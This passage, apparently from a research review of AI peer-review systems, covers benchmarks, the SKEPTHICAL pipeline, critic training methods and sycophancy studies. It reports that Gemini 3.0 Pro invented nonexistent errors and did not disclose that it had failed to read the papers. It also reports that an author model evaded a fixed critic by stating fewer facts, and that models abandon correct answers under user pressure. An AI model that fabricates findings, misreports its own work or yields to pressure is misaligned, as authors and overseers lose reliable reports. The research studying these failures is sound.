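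Some faults are very hard to catch without checking a claim against its source. In one test paper, the researchers altered a figure quoted from an earlier study, the probability that a metal-rich star has a "cold Jupiter" (a giant planet far from its star). They changed it from 14.3% to 16.5%. Both values look plausible, but a reviewer can find the right one in the cited study.

In the *mathematics module*, Gemini 2.5 Pro first extracts the paper's central equations and derivations and prepares a check for each. Claude Opus 4.7 confirms that the code for each check matches the equation in the paper. It also compares equations that the paper states without deriving against their standard form, because even a flawless derivation can start from the wrong equation. Computer algebra software then tests the mathematics symbolically and, where an equation contains variables, at ten random sets of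 values. A separate program checks the units. Claude combines the results into a verdict of pass, fail or uncertain. The "uncertain" verdict is for claims the module can't settle, which the restaurant reviewers often rejected.

The *numerics module* has two models from different companies list the numbers in the paper that are worth checking. For each number, both must quote a passage of at least eight consecutive words that contains it. Software keeps only the entries on which the two models agree. A third model then reads the number from the quoted passage without seeing their answer, and the check goes ahead only if all three match. Python code does the arithmetic, for example by adding up a table column or comparing a figure in the abstract with the same figure in the body. Another model reads the whole paper for inconsistencies that these fixed checks would miss, and the software discards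 any finding whose quotation does not appear in the paper.

A small test of Gemini 3.0 Pro shows the need for quotations. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) asked the model to find errors they had planted in academic papers. In six batches of eight papers, it found only 4 of 144 errors and reported others that did not exist, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster". A text search would have shown that these phrases were not in the papers. The model may have failed to open the files rather than been overwhelmed by them, since it was given links instead of the papers' text and had found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven papers. Either way, it did not report that it had failed to check the papers.

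The *general-issues module* looks for everything else, such as contradictions, sweeping conclusions and missing evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each review the paper with the same checklist, which includes matching every mention of a figure, table or result to the item itself. GPT-5.1, from a third company, merges the two reports, so that neither of the first two models decides which objections to keep. GPT-5.4 also reads the paper without a checklist, to catch broader concerns and help rank the rest. No software tests these general objections, so the module relies on a second opinion from another model as a safeguard.

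### The benchmark

The test set consists of 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July, all of 20 pages or fewer. Both dates fall after the training cutoff of every model in the study. Each paper has one clean version and three altered copies. Each altered copy has four planted errors, one each in its citations, numbers, mathematics and general content. Each type of error is subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. One astrophysics paper had too few equations to alter, so the total is 357 errors instead of 360.

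In one paper's abstract, a subtle numerical error changed the upper end of a range from 0.34 to 0.35. A clear one changed −1.5 to −5.1, and a blatant one made two shares of a whole add up to 115%. The general errors ran from a typo to an abstract that contradicted the body of the paper.

Three models from different companies judged whether each review had found each error. One of the researchers independently repeated 132 of these judgments for a single paper and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel had counted an error as found and the researcher had not, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

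The researchers ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with two prompts each. The short prompt is one sentence asking for a journal referee's report. The long, "structured" prompt contains SKEPTHICAL's operating instructions, adapted for a model without tools. The researchers also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on Opus 4.7 with a short and a long prompt. Claude Code could run programs and fetch papers. The table gives results, in percent, for nine of the twelve systems.

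| Reviewer | All errors: astrophysics | All errors: machine learning | Citation errors: astrophysics | Citation errors: machine learning | Flags judged false: astrophysics | Flags judged false: machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKEPTHICAL | 70.6 | 76.7 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5 | 63.9 | 22.2 | 28.9 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3 | 81.1 | 18.2 | 57.8 | 3.4 | 13.0 |
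| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7 | 43.9 | 9.3 | 13.3 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3 | 72.2 | 20.9 | 57.8 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3 | 51.1 | 11.1 | 26.7 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 28.8 | 34.4 | 8.9 | 15.6 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0 | 73.3 | 26.7 | 60.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 |

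The last two columns give the benchmark's "false-positive rate", the share of flags on clean copies that the adjudicators judged clearly false.

The other three systems were already available to authors. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 40.7% of the errors in astrophysics, the only field the researchers ran it on. OpenReviewer-8B (a small model trained on conference reviews) and the PaperAudit-Bench detector each found less than 3% in either field.

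With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 found 48.6 percentage points more of the errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro in astrophysics and 52.8 points more in machine learning. Most of the gap came from mathematics and numbers. The long prompt narrowed the gap to 24 and 30 points because it helped the weaker models more. It therefore makes sense to consider which model a reviewer runs on before considering how many agents it has.

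Switching Claude Code from the short prompt to the long one raised detection by 32.2 points in astrophysics and 38.9 in machine learning, with the same model and tools. On the astrophysics papers, the agent only read the PDF and replied when given the short prompt, but wrote and ran 21 Python scripts when given the long one. Access to tools alone helped little, since Claude Code with the short prompt found fewer errors than a single call to Opus 4.7.

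When the instructions called for checks, the tools did help with astrophysics papers. Claude Code's detection rate was 12 percentage points higher for numerical errors and 16.4 points higher for mathematical errors than that of a single call using the same long prompt. Neither difference was statistically significant for machine learning papers, which had fewer equations.

### When looking up the source helps

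SKEPTHICAL has to retrieve cited papers. Claude Code could retrieve them too, but never did so on the astrophysics papers, even with the long prompt. SKEPTHICAL found 46.7% of the citation errors in those papers, and no other system found more than 26.7%. SKEPTHICAL had no such lead on the machine learning papers, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each found 57.8% of the citation errors with the long prompt, without opening any cited papers.

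To explain the difference, the researchers had Claude sort the citation errors by what a reader would need to catch them. In machine learning, a reader familiar with the field could have rejected 14 of the 45 without looking anything up, for instance because a well-known method was credited to the wrong paper. In astrophysics, this was true of only 4 of the 45.

With the long prompt, the three models together found 16.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning. About a quarter of this gap comes from the different mix of errors in the two fields. If the machine-learning errors had had the same mix as those in astrophysics, the models would still have found 39.6% of them. The rest of the gap is probably because the models know the machine-learning literature better. Looking up a source helps most when the model doesn't already know what the source says.

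Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the machine-learning ones, so differences in how the two models write errors could also have affected the results.

SKEPTHICAL still missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics, mainly because it never selected the altered statement for checking. Selection also limited the numerics module, although its report identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that SKEPTHICAL found in astrophysics. The mathematics module's report identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors, most of which turned up in the general reading of the paper, without computer algebra. These attributions are approximate because Claude made them in a single pass.

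### False flags and the cost of avoiding them

Much of SKEPTHICAL's lead in detecting errors disappears when a single model call gets a better prompt. The researchers wrote a 471-word prompt that lists the four kinds of error, with brief examples, and leaves out the detailed procedures. With this prompt, a single call to GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, rates statistically indistinguishable from SKEPTHICAL's.

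The difference was in the share of false flags. The adjudicators judged 17.1% of GPT-5.5's flags false in astrophysics and 21.4% in machine learning, compared with 2.8% (3 of 106) and 4.0% (4 of 99) of SKEPTHICAL's. If those figures hold up, checking claims mainly saves authors from answering bad objections. But it costs $2.41 per astrophysics paper, while a single call with the long prompt averages $0.55.

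However, the benchmark used SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics module to decide whether mathematical flags were false, so a mistake the module makes while reviewing could go unnoticed when the same module checks the result. No human checked the verdicts on false flags. For general issues, the judges' votes correlated only weakly to moderately, at 0.32 to 0.58. SKEPTHICAL's flags may well be more reliable than those of the other systems, but an independent check could give a less favorable figure.

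Mathematical flags were the least reliable kind. Across the systems that used frontier models, the module judged 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, while the panel judged 3% of general flags false. Mathematical flags made up half of all false flags. The benchmark does not isolate the reason, but two other studies suggest that models misunderstand the work they check. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025), experts who examined models' objections to published papers found that the models overlooked conventions of the field and misread calculations that skipped steps, much as a student might. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that computer scientists who tried the tool found it sometimes declared a proof wrong because it had misunderstood the argument.

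Part of the difference may also come from how objections are judged. Software can show that an objection to an equation is wrong, but an objection that a conclusion is too broad is rarely clearly false.

Extra stages do not always improve a reviewer. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields and compared two open-source systems with a single plain prompt. OpenAIReview reads a paper passage by passage, keeps a running summary, and tells the model to check whether the surrounding text resolves a concern before raising it. With GPT-5.5, it detected 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% for the plain prompt. The other system, 'coarse, gives each section its own agent, adds a check of proofs and ends with an editorial filter. It found fewer errors than the plain prompt with all four models it was tried on. With Grok 4.1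 Fast, it found 12.8% instead of 31.4%. The filter may have removed sound objections along with bad ones, but the experiment did not test the stages separately.

Combining reviewers also finds more errors. The six models behind OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the errors, because they missed different ones. But the author also receives all their mistaken objections. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical one. A person would have to read about 100 issues to get one critical error.

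### Planted errors and natural ones

All of these detection rates come from errors that language models planted, and real authors may make different mistakes. Researchers still plant errors because natural ones are hard to use. *FLAWS* explains that retraction notices are often vague and that a withdrawn preprint may contain other, unrecorded errors. Finding and confirming natural errors by hand is also slow.

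*FLAWS* contains 713 planted errors, each designed to invalidate a main claim of a machine-learning paper. The reviewer has to point to the passage containing the error, so a generic complaint about weak evidence gets no credit. It can name up to ten passages, starting with the most suspect. GPT 5, the best of five models from 2025, included the right passage 39.1% of the time, and had it among its first three guesses 19.2% of the time.

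Planted errors can also be too easy to spot. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Sakana AI, planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 conference papers and asked people to examine 50 of them. The raters found that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighboring sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A clumsy transition can help a reviewer notice an altered passage without following the science.

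The reviewer in the same study caught more than 70% of the planted contradictions that directly undermined a paper's main claims. On preprints that their authors had withdrawn, it identified the stated error in 16% of cases under a strict standard and in 26% when a similar complaint also counted.

The origin of the errors is only one possible reason for the large drop. The planted errors were in machine-learning papers, which Teo and colleagues had designed the reviewer for, while most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics. A planted error counted as found if any of four reviews mentioned it. Some withdrawal notices also gave very little detail. One listed the reason as "a flaw in Lemma 9", and a review that questioned that lemma got no credit under the strict standard.

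Son and colleagues had reported an even lower figure in 2025. Their collection, SPOT, contains 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, with a precision of 6.1%. Son and colleagues counted every flag that did not match a known error as false, and considered unrecorded errors very unlikely. But Parekh and colleagues cite a 2025 study of technical documents by Lovering and colleagues in which most of the unplanned flags were genuine, so the 6.1% may be too low.

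SPOT also combines very different tasks. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images.

Newer systems do much better on proofs. Jayaram and colleagues tested Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) on 29 errors in mathematics and computer-science papers from SPOT. PAT divides a paper into sections, spends more computation on the difficult ones and uses web searches to check the combined report. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%), while PAT, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In one case, the single call accepted a false claim about a class of mathematical spaces, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

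The rise from 21.1% to 89.7% overstates the progress. The new test left out images, and its grader was more lenient than the original, accepting any logically equivalent description of an error. The corrections had also been public for some time, so the model could have seen them in training or found them through a search. Teo and colleagues turned off their literature search on withdrawn papers for this reason. The comparison between one call and PAT is more reliable because both used the same papers and grader, but Jayaram and colleagues don't report precision for either.

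Natural errors in figures remain much harder to catch. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) tested six models on 31 papers in which a figure or table is known to contradict the text. The models were given the pages and a neutral request for a review, and only about 3% of the reviews identified the contradiction. Asking them to compare each figure with the text might work better. Still, the result shows that a high score on proofs is weak evidence that a reviewer will catch errors in figures.

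### Whether a broken argument changes the review

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) compared reviews of a paper with reviews of *counterfactual* versions, copies changed only in a chosen respect. In some copies they broke the link between evidence and conclusion, for example by reversing a causal claim or lowering a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807. In others they made harmless changes, such as switching from American to British spelling.

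The study covered 133 papers and 12 reviewer set-ups, most of which ran on models such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1. Dycke and Gurevych measured how much each review discussed soundness, how positive it was and what score it gave. Breaking a paper's argument changed none of these measures significantly more than harmless edits did. To check that their method could detect a difference, they also edited some reviews to mention the known fault and lowered the scores, and the method clearly detected the change.

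The harmless edits are the most useful addition because they serve as a control. They changed the content of many reviews considerably, so a new complaint after an error is planted may reflect ordinary variation and doesn't prove that the reviewer noticed the error.

Dycke and Gurevych acknowledge that the errors they planted probably differ from natural ones, but argue that this matters less when a reviewer fails the test than when it passes. They reason that a reviewer that overlooks broken logic under controlled conditions will also overlook it in real papers, while one that passes may still fail in practice. The argument holds if the planted errors are at least as easy to see as natural ones. That seems likely for a reversed conclusion, but less certain for a single altered number.

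Their measures can also miss an occasional correct objection. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems on 115 of the altered papers and counted a success whenever the review listed the error among the weaknesses. The best system found 27% of the errors, and an older design running on a much larger model found 21%. In some of the failures, ProReviewer had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the final review.

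Scores are an especially weak sign of what a reviewer has noticed. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in a paper's text so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Some of those quotations came from the reviews' summaries, where the model may have been repeating the paper without noticing the contradiction.

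### What is missing from a paper

Most planted errors change a paper's text, but authors also leave things out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy to separate the models, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information that readers would need. The best system, GPT-5.5, then found 71. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. From one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would have asked whether they had left any out.

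The systems that found more errors generally made more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 errors, while Reviewer3, a commercial tool, made 125 comments and found 30. Nobody checked the remaining comments, so the test cannot show how many were worth reading.

More recent models still miss overstated claims. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 200 papers with 717 known issues. GPT-6 Astra found every issue in 46% of the papers, and no other model did so in more than 24.5%. On average, the models found 50% of the issues in formal results but only 35% of the places where the prose went beyond what the mathematics supported.

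Nobody yet knows how common each kind of error is in ordinary papers. Litvak spread the planted errors evenly across categories, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* used almost equal numbers of its four types. If real authors omit information or overstate their findings more often than they make algebra mistakes, a reviewer will catch a smaller share of errors in practice than it does on these benchmarks.

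## Training models to criticise

Prompts and tools don't change the underlying model, including any reluctance to object that it picked up in its original training. Developers can also train the model further to make it a better critic. The simplest method is to train it on thousands of human reviews so that it learns to write similar ones.

### Imitating human reviewers

In *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) used this method on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They collected 36,000 papers submitted since 2022 to ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, along with 141,000 reviews. They dropped unusually long and short texts and kept only reviews whose writers had said they were fairly confident, which left about 79,000. Where possible, they used the first version of each paper, since later versions may already fix the faults reviewers complained about.

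The training made the model's ratings much lower. On 400 papers it had not seen, its average rating was 5.4 out of 10, the same as the human average, while GPT-4o averaged 7.7 with the same prompt. The trained model's rating of a paper differed from the average human rating of that paper by 0.96 points on average, compared with 2.34 for GPT-4o.

Those ratings are weak evidence that the model judged the papers well. The human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, a reviewer that gave every paper 5.4 without reading it would also be off by about 0.96 points on average. The model matched at least one human reviewer's rating on 55.5% of papers, but each paper had about four reviews, so a middling score would often match one of them.

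Idahl and Ahmadi also had GPT-4o judge which of two reviews was closer to the human ones, and it usually picked the trained model's. They acknowledge that similarity to human reviews may not mean quality. Their evaluation did not test whether the objections were correct, and in the SKEPTHICAL benchmark their model found less than 3% of the planted errors.

This result is unsurprising given the training method. The model learns to predict each word of a review from the paper and the preceding words. Requests for more baselines or larger datasets suit many papers, so the model can learn to predict them without checking anything. A particular error appears in only one paper and takes work to find, and the human reviewers may have missed it too. Idahl and Ahmadi also removed the papers' appendices, which the reviewers could have read. Some of the training reviews therefore probably discuss material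 the model never received, which could teach it to comment on things it hasn't seen.

Imitation has limits even when the examples are known to be right. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had a larger model judge solutions to mathematics problems and kept about 10,000 judgments with correct verdicts. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B, an open model from Alibaba, on these. This raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6% on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. But its criticism hardly helped the original model, which solved 14.4% of the problems on its own and 15.0% after revising its answers in response to the trained critic.

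Many critiques reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and others located the error without explaining how to fix it. If the test solutions were a representative sample, about 86% of them were wrong, so a critic that rejected every solution would have scored higher than the 80.6%.

### Rewarding criticism that helps

Reinforcement learning gives the model a score for each critique it writes, so developers have to decide what earns a high score. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) relied on human feedback for this. Their models, which OpenAI called CriticGPT, wrote comments on code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people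 had rated "flawless", although most of that data was not code.

CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs. OpenAI also considered this kind of false alarm when it designed its later code reviewer. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and they reported fewer invented ones. Rewarding a critic based on human preference is risky, because a rater may prefer an objection that is convincing but wrong.

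Tang and colleagues replaced the rater with an answer key. Their critic reads a solution, gives a verdict of right or wrong, and suggests how to revise it. The model that wrote the solution (the author model) then produces several revisions. Two rewards follow:

V = 1 if the verdict is correct, and 0 otherwise

R = k/m if the solution is wrong and the critic says so, and 0 otherwise

Here m is the number of revisions, which is eight, and k is the number that reach the right answer. The total reward is V + λR, where λ sets how much the revisions count.

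An invented example shows why both parts are needed. A shirt costs $80, and a shop takes off 25% and then adds 10% tax. The right price is $66, but one solution subtracts $25 instead of 25% and gets $60.50. The table compares RefCritic's rewards with a simpler scheme that rewards only detection, giving the critic 1 point whenever it flags a wrong solution. In this example, a bare "This is wrong" is assumed to lead to two correct revisions out of eight.

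| Solution | Critique | Detection alone | Correct verdict (V) | Both rewards (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ($60.50) | "This is wrong." | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Wrong ($60.50) | "This is wrong. Add the tax before the discount." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong ($60.50) | "This is wrong. 25% of $80 is $20." | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right ($66) | "This is wrong." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right ($66) | "This is right." | 0 | 1 | 1 |

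With a reward for detection alone, the critic scores the same whether it objects to the right solution or approves it, so it can earn the highest possible score by saying "This is wrong" every time. With the verdict reward, false alarms lower its score, but the misleading advice about tax still scores as high as the correct explanation. Adding the revision reward gives the two different scores.

The revision reward encourages the critic to object at a lower probability of error, because the critic can earn it only by objecting. Suppose a solution has a probability p of being wrong, and a share r of the revisions would succeed. Approving the solution earns 1 − p on average, and objecting earns p(1 + r) when λ is 1. Objecting therefore earns more whenever p is above 1/(2 + r). If half of the revisions would succeed, this threshold is 40%, compared with 50% under the verdict reward alone.

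The mix of training examples also affects the threshold. Tang and colleagues kept at most one right and one wrong solution per problem, so that neither kind dominated. A verdict reward on an even mix favors a threshold (c) of zero, which is too low for work with few faults. If 50 of 1,000 claims were flawed, a reviewer as sensitive as the hypothetical reviewer A (a d′ of 2.12) would catch about 43 of the flaws at that threshold but wrongly flag about 137 sound claims.

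Tang and colleagues trained the critic with the verdict reward alone for 600 steps, because producing revisions takes a lot of compute, and then with both rewards for another 300. The author model's score on the 2025 AIME problems after revision was 15.0% with the imitation-trained critic, 18.5% after the first phase and 21.2% after the second. When they continued with the verdict reward alone instead, the score reached 19.6%, so most of the gain came from rewarding correct verdicts, and the revision reward added 1.6 percentage points. With a stronger starting model, the second phase helped on the 2025 problems but made almost no difference on two other sets.

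Rewarding the critic only for its verdicts improved its advice, even though imitation had already made the verdicts accurate. One likely reason is that the critic learned to work through the solutions more thoroughly. Its average critique grew from about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to 3,500 over the whole training.

The critic also got better at telling sound solutions from faulty ones. The Qwen critic scored 68.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 49.7 for the original model. ProcessBench tests whether a critic can find the first faulty step in a solution. The score is low if the critic does badly on either sound or faulty solutions, so a critic that always objects scores poorly.

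### Judging first, then helping

Rewarding a critic only for a correct final answer can make it too cautious. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic of 3 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems. In one version, the reward was 1 if the revised answer was correct. That critic rarely led the author model to spoil a correct answer, but it didn't get much better at helping to fix wrong ones. The author model solved about two-thirds of these problems without help, so a critic that approved everything would already receive most of the reward.

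Another version gave a reward of 1 for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for leaving a correct one intact. That critic became too aggressive, fixing more errors but also spoiling more correct answers. In both cases the critic got better at judging one kind of solution and worse at judging the other, as happens when a reviewer's threshold for objecting moves without much gain in sensitivity.

Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The first teaches the critic to judge whether a solution is right, and the second teaches it to give useful advice without losing that ability. With V as before, and A equal to 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 otherwise, the critic maximizes:

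Stage 1: V − β × (drift from the imitation-trained critic)

Stage 2: A + 0.2V − β × (drift from the stage 1 critic)

The drift terms measure how far the critic's output has moved from the earlier version's, and β is a small constant. The drift terms keep the critic from changing so much that it loses what it learned before.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 3-billion-parameter author model solved 36.9% on its own, 44.2% with a critic trained by imitation and 48.6% with the two-stage critic. Verdict accuracy was 66.5% for the imitation-trained critic and 82.8% for the two-stage critic. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the imitation-trained critic lowered the accuracy of the answers from 50.0% to 46.5%, while the two-stage critic raised it to 56.7%.

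The order of the stages matters less than the failed experiments might suggest. Without the first stage, the critic still reached 47.6% on MATH, because the second stage also includes the verdict reward. Removing that reward and the drift term from the second stage lowered the MATH result to 47.3% and verdict accuracy to 77.7%.

These gains also depend on the author following the critique. Xi and colleagues first trained the author model to do this faithfully when revising its answers. A human author may ignore a good objection or follow a bad one only in part, and a critic trained this way has not been trained with authors who do either.

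### Letting a validator rule on the objection

Most writing has no answer key, but some of the claims in it can still be checked. *RLAC* (2025) describes a method in which the critic names one likely fault, such as a suspicious fact in a biography or a test that a program might fail. An external validator then rules on it. For biographies, this is a tool that checks facts against Wikipedia. If F is 1 when the validator confirms the fault and 0 when it does not, the rewards are:

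Critic: F

Author model: 1 − F

The training therefore doesn't reward the critic for wrong objections. The two models take turns training. The critic is trained to find the author model's remaining weaknesses, and the author model is trained to fix them. Both use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate preference model.

In eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3 8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 439,000 checks during training, compared with 77,000 for the method that reached 88.9%. The gains on code were smaller. The stronger of two starting models improved its average score across several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6.

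The validator has to be reliable. When the researchers replaced its rulings with random ones, a smaller author model ended up slightly less accurate than before training. They also tried a critic that did not learn during training. The author model learned to avoid the faults this critic tended to look for, partly by stating fewer facts. Soon about 81% of the facts the critic flagged as suspicious were correct.

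Even with a critic that kept learning, about 60% of its objections were wrong by the sixteenth round. This is partly because the biographies had fewer errors left to find, and because the critic had to name a suspected error every time and could not approve a text. A wrong guess in training uses only one automatic check, but if the same critic reviewed a human author's work, the author would have to answer each wrong objection.

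Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning makes models better critics comes from mathematics, code and short factual texts. On science questions, revising in response to RefCritic's stronger critic raised accuracy only from 58.7% to 59.3%, and Tang and colleagues note that the critic's value in specialized professional work still needs to be investigated. The results may not hold for scientific papers or legal briefs.

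Checks like SKEPTHICAL's on a paper's arithmetic and citations could supply some of the same rewards. But no program can reliably determine whether a control group was adequate or whether a precedent applies to a new case. Rewarding a critic only for faults that a validator can confirm would do little to teach it to raise objections of this kind, which may be the ones an author most needs to hear.

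### Training against sycophancy

A reviewer that finds a real fault must also maintain its criticism when the author objects. A common way to teach this is to fine-tune the model on examples where it disagrees with a user who is wrong. However, a model can do well on these examples by disagreeing with every user, a problem called over-correction.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested for it with 1,000 questions that the models had first answered wrongly. The user then suggested the correct answer, saying "I think the answer is …, I am not sure", and the test measured how often the model accepted it. A model that accepts every suggestion would score 100%, so the result needs to be compared with a test in which the user is wrong. The table shows both results, in percent, for two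 7-billion-parameter models.

| Method | Correct when the user is wrong: Mistral | Correct when the user is wrong: Qwen2.5 | Accepts a correct suggestion: Mistral | Accepts a correct suggestion: Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, asked to reason step by step | 9.3 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 73.3 |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 23.8 | 21.6 | 27.4 | 46.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 31.4 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 50.2 |
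| SMART | 42.6 | 50.3 | 64.8 | 79.6 |

Fine-tuning against sycophancy worked poorly. When the user was wrong, the models still gave the wrong answer more than three-quarters of the time, and they now also rejected most correct suggestions. Llama 2, the third model in the study, accepted only 35.2% of correct suggestions after this training.

SMART, the method that Beigi and colleagues propose, did better on both tests by rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer. It first explores many lines of reasoning for each question, branching more where the model is uncertain. Each step then earns a reward equal to the uncertainty it removes:

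progress = H(before the step) − H(after the step)

H is the entropy of the model's possible answers, which is high when many answers seem about equally likely and zero when only one remains. A correct final answer earns a further reward. The model then trains on these paths and learns to work through a question before responding to the user's opinion. The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones that already reason at length may gain less.

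The choice of examples can also discourage constant disagreement. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) built 1,000 preference pairs from trivia questions. In half of the prompts, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked whether it was right, and the preferred response corrected it. The other half used the same wording with the right answer, and the preferred response agreed. The user's opinion alone doesn't indicate whether to agree, so the model has to rely on its knowledge of the question.

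After DPO on these pairs, sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B. Pandey balanced the pairs to keep the models from disagreeing constantly, but did not train on unbalanced pairs for comparison, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the balance helped.

Pandey's main finding suggests why a small amount of training can have such a large effect. In 12 open models, many of the same attention heads (components that move information between words) were active when a model judged a false statement and when a user expressed belief in one. In Gemma 2 2B, switching these heads off raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements stayed at about 70%. After training against sycophancy, the internal signal of falsehood was about as readable as before. The models apparently detected many of the users' errors before this training, which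 mainly made them more likely to point the errors out. Such training would not help a reviewer with errors it can't detect.

### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

Trivia questions with a bare opinion attached don't teach a model what to do when the user offers evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two situations separately in August 2026. After a correct first answer, the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" After a wrong first answer, the model received a note with evidence for the right one. They calculated two rates:

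yielding = correct answers abandoned under pressure / correct first answers

updating = wrong answers corrected after evidence / wrong first answers

A good model has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. The table gives the averages over four sets of questions before any extra training. In the last column, the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, beginning with "I think", instead of as a reference.

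| Model | Yields to pressure | Updates after a reference note | Updates after the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Training the models to resist pressure often made them worse at using evidence. In the clearest case, on a set of fact-checking questions, it lowered Llama 3.1's rate of yielding to pressure by 32.9 percentage points and its rate of updating on evidence by 53.7 points. Training only on evidence could raise both rates, as it did on algebra problems, where the same model's updating rate rose by 15.0 points and its yielding rate by 11.7.

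The trade-off is common but not inevitable. On questions about little-known people and things, training Llama 3.1 only to resist pressure improved both rates. Training on both goals together improved both rates in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, which is better than the paper's title might suggest. Three of the seven failures involved Qwen3, the model that yielded least before training.

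To look for a cause, Ma and colleagues identified the parts of each model that contributed most to yielding to pressure and to updating on evidence. On one question set, between 32 and 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same for both behaviors, as were 26 to 35 of the top 50 attention heads. Pressure and evidence also shifted the models' internal activity in similar directions, so a change that weakens the response to one is likely to weaken the response to the other. The researchers then adjusted the activity directly. Removing the overlap between the two directions raised the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding from 5 to 10 out of 36. Some separation is therefore possible, but the method is far from a solution because it did not achieve this result in the other 26 settings.

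### How a reviewer should respond to a rebuttal

Both behaviors matter when an author answers an objection. Suppose a reviewer points out that a clinical paper lists 40 patients in the text and 44 in a table. The author insists that both numbers are correct and says the table includes four patients who later withdrew, citing a diagram on page 6. The reviewer should give the insistence no weight, check the diagram, and drop the objection only if the diagram confirms the explanation.

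Over-correction would be especially harmful in a reviewer that raises many false alarms, because authors could no longer correct them with evidence. Testing a reviewer therefore requires measuring both the share of sound objections it drops when an author merely insists and the share of mistaken ones it withdraws when shown evidence.

A good test would also include authors who cite evidence that doesn't support them, for instance by pointing to a diagram on page 6 that shows no withdrawals. Ma and colleagues used only evidence for the correct answer, so a model could score well on updating by trusting any reference it received. The small models that Shapira and colleagues tested often accepted a bad argument even after a warning about sycophancy, which suggests the risk is real. Legal models can also give in when someone disagrees with them.

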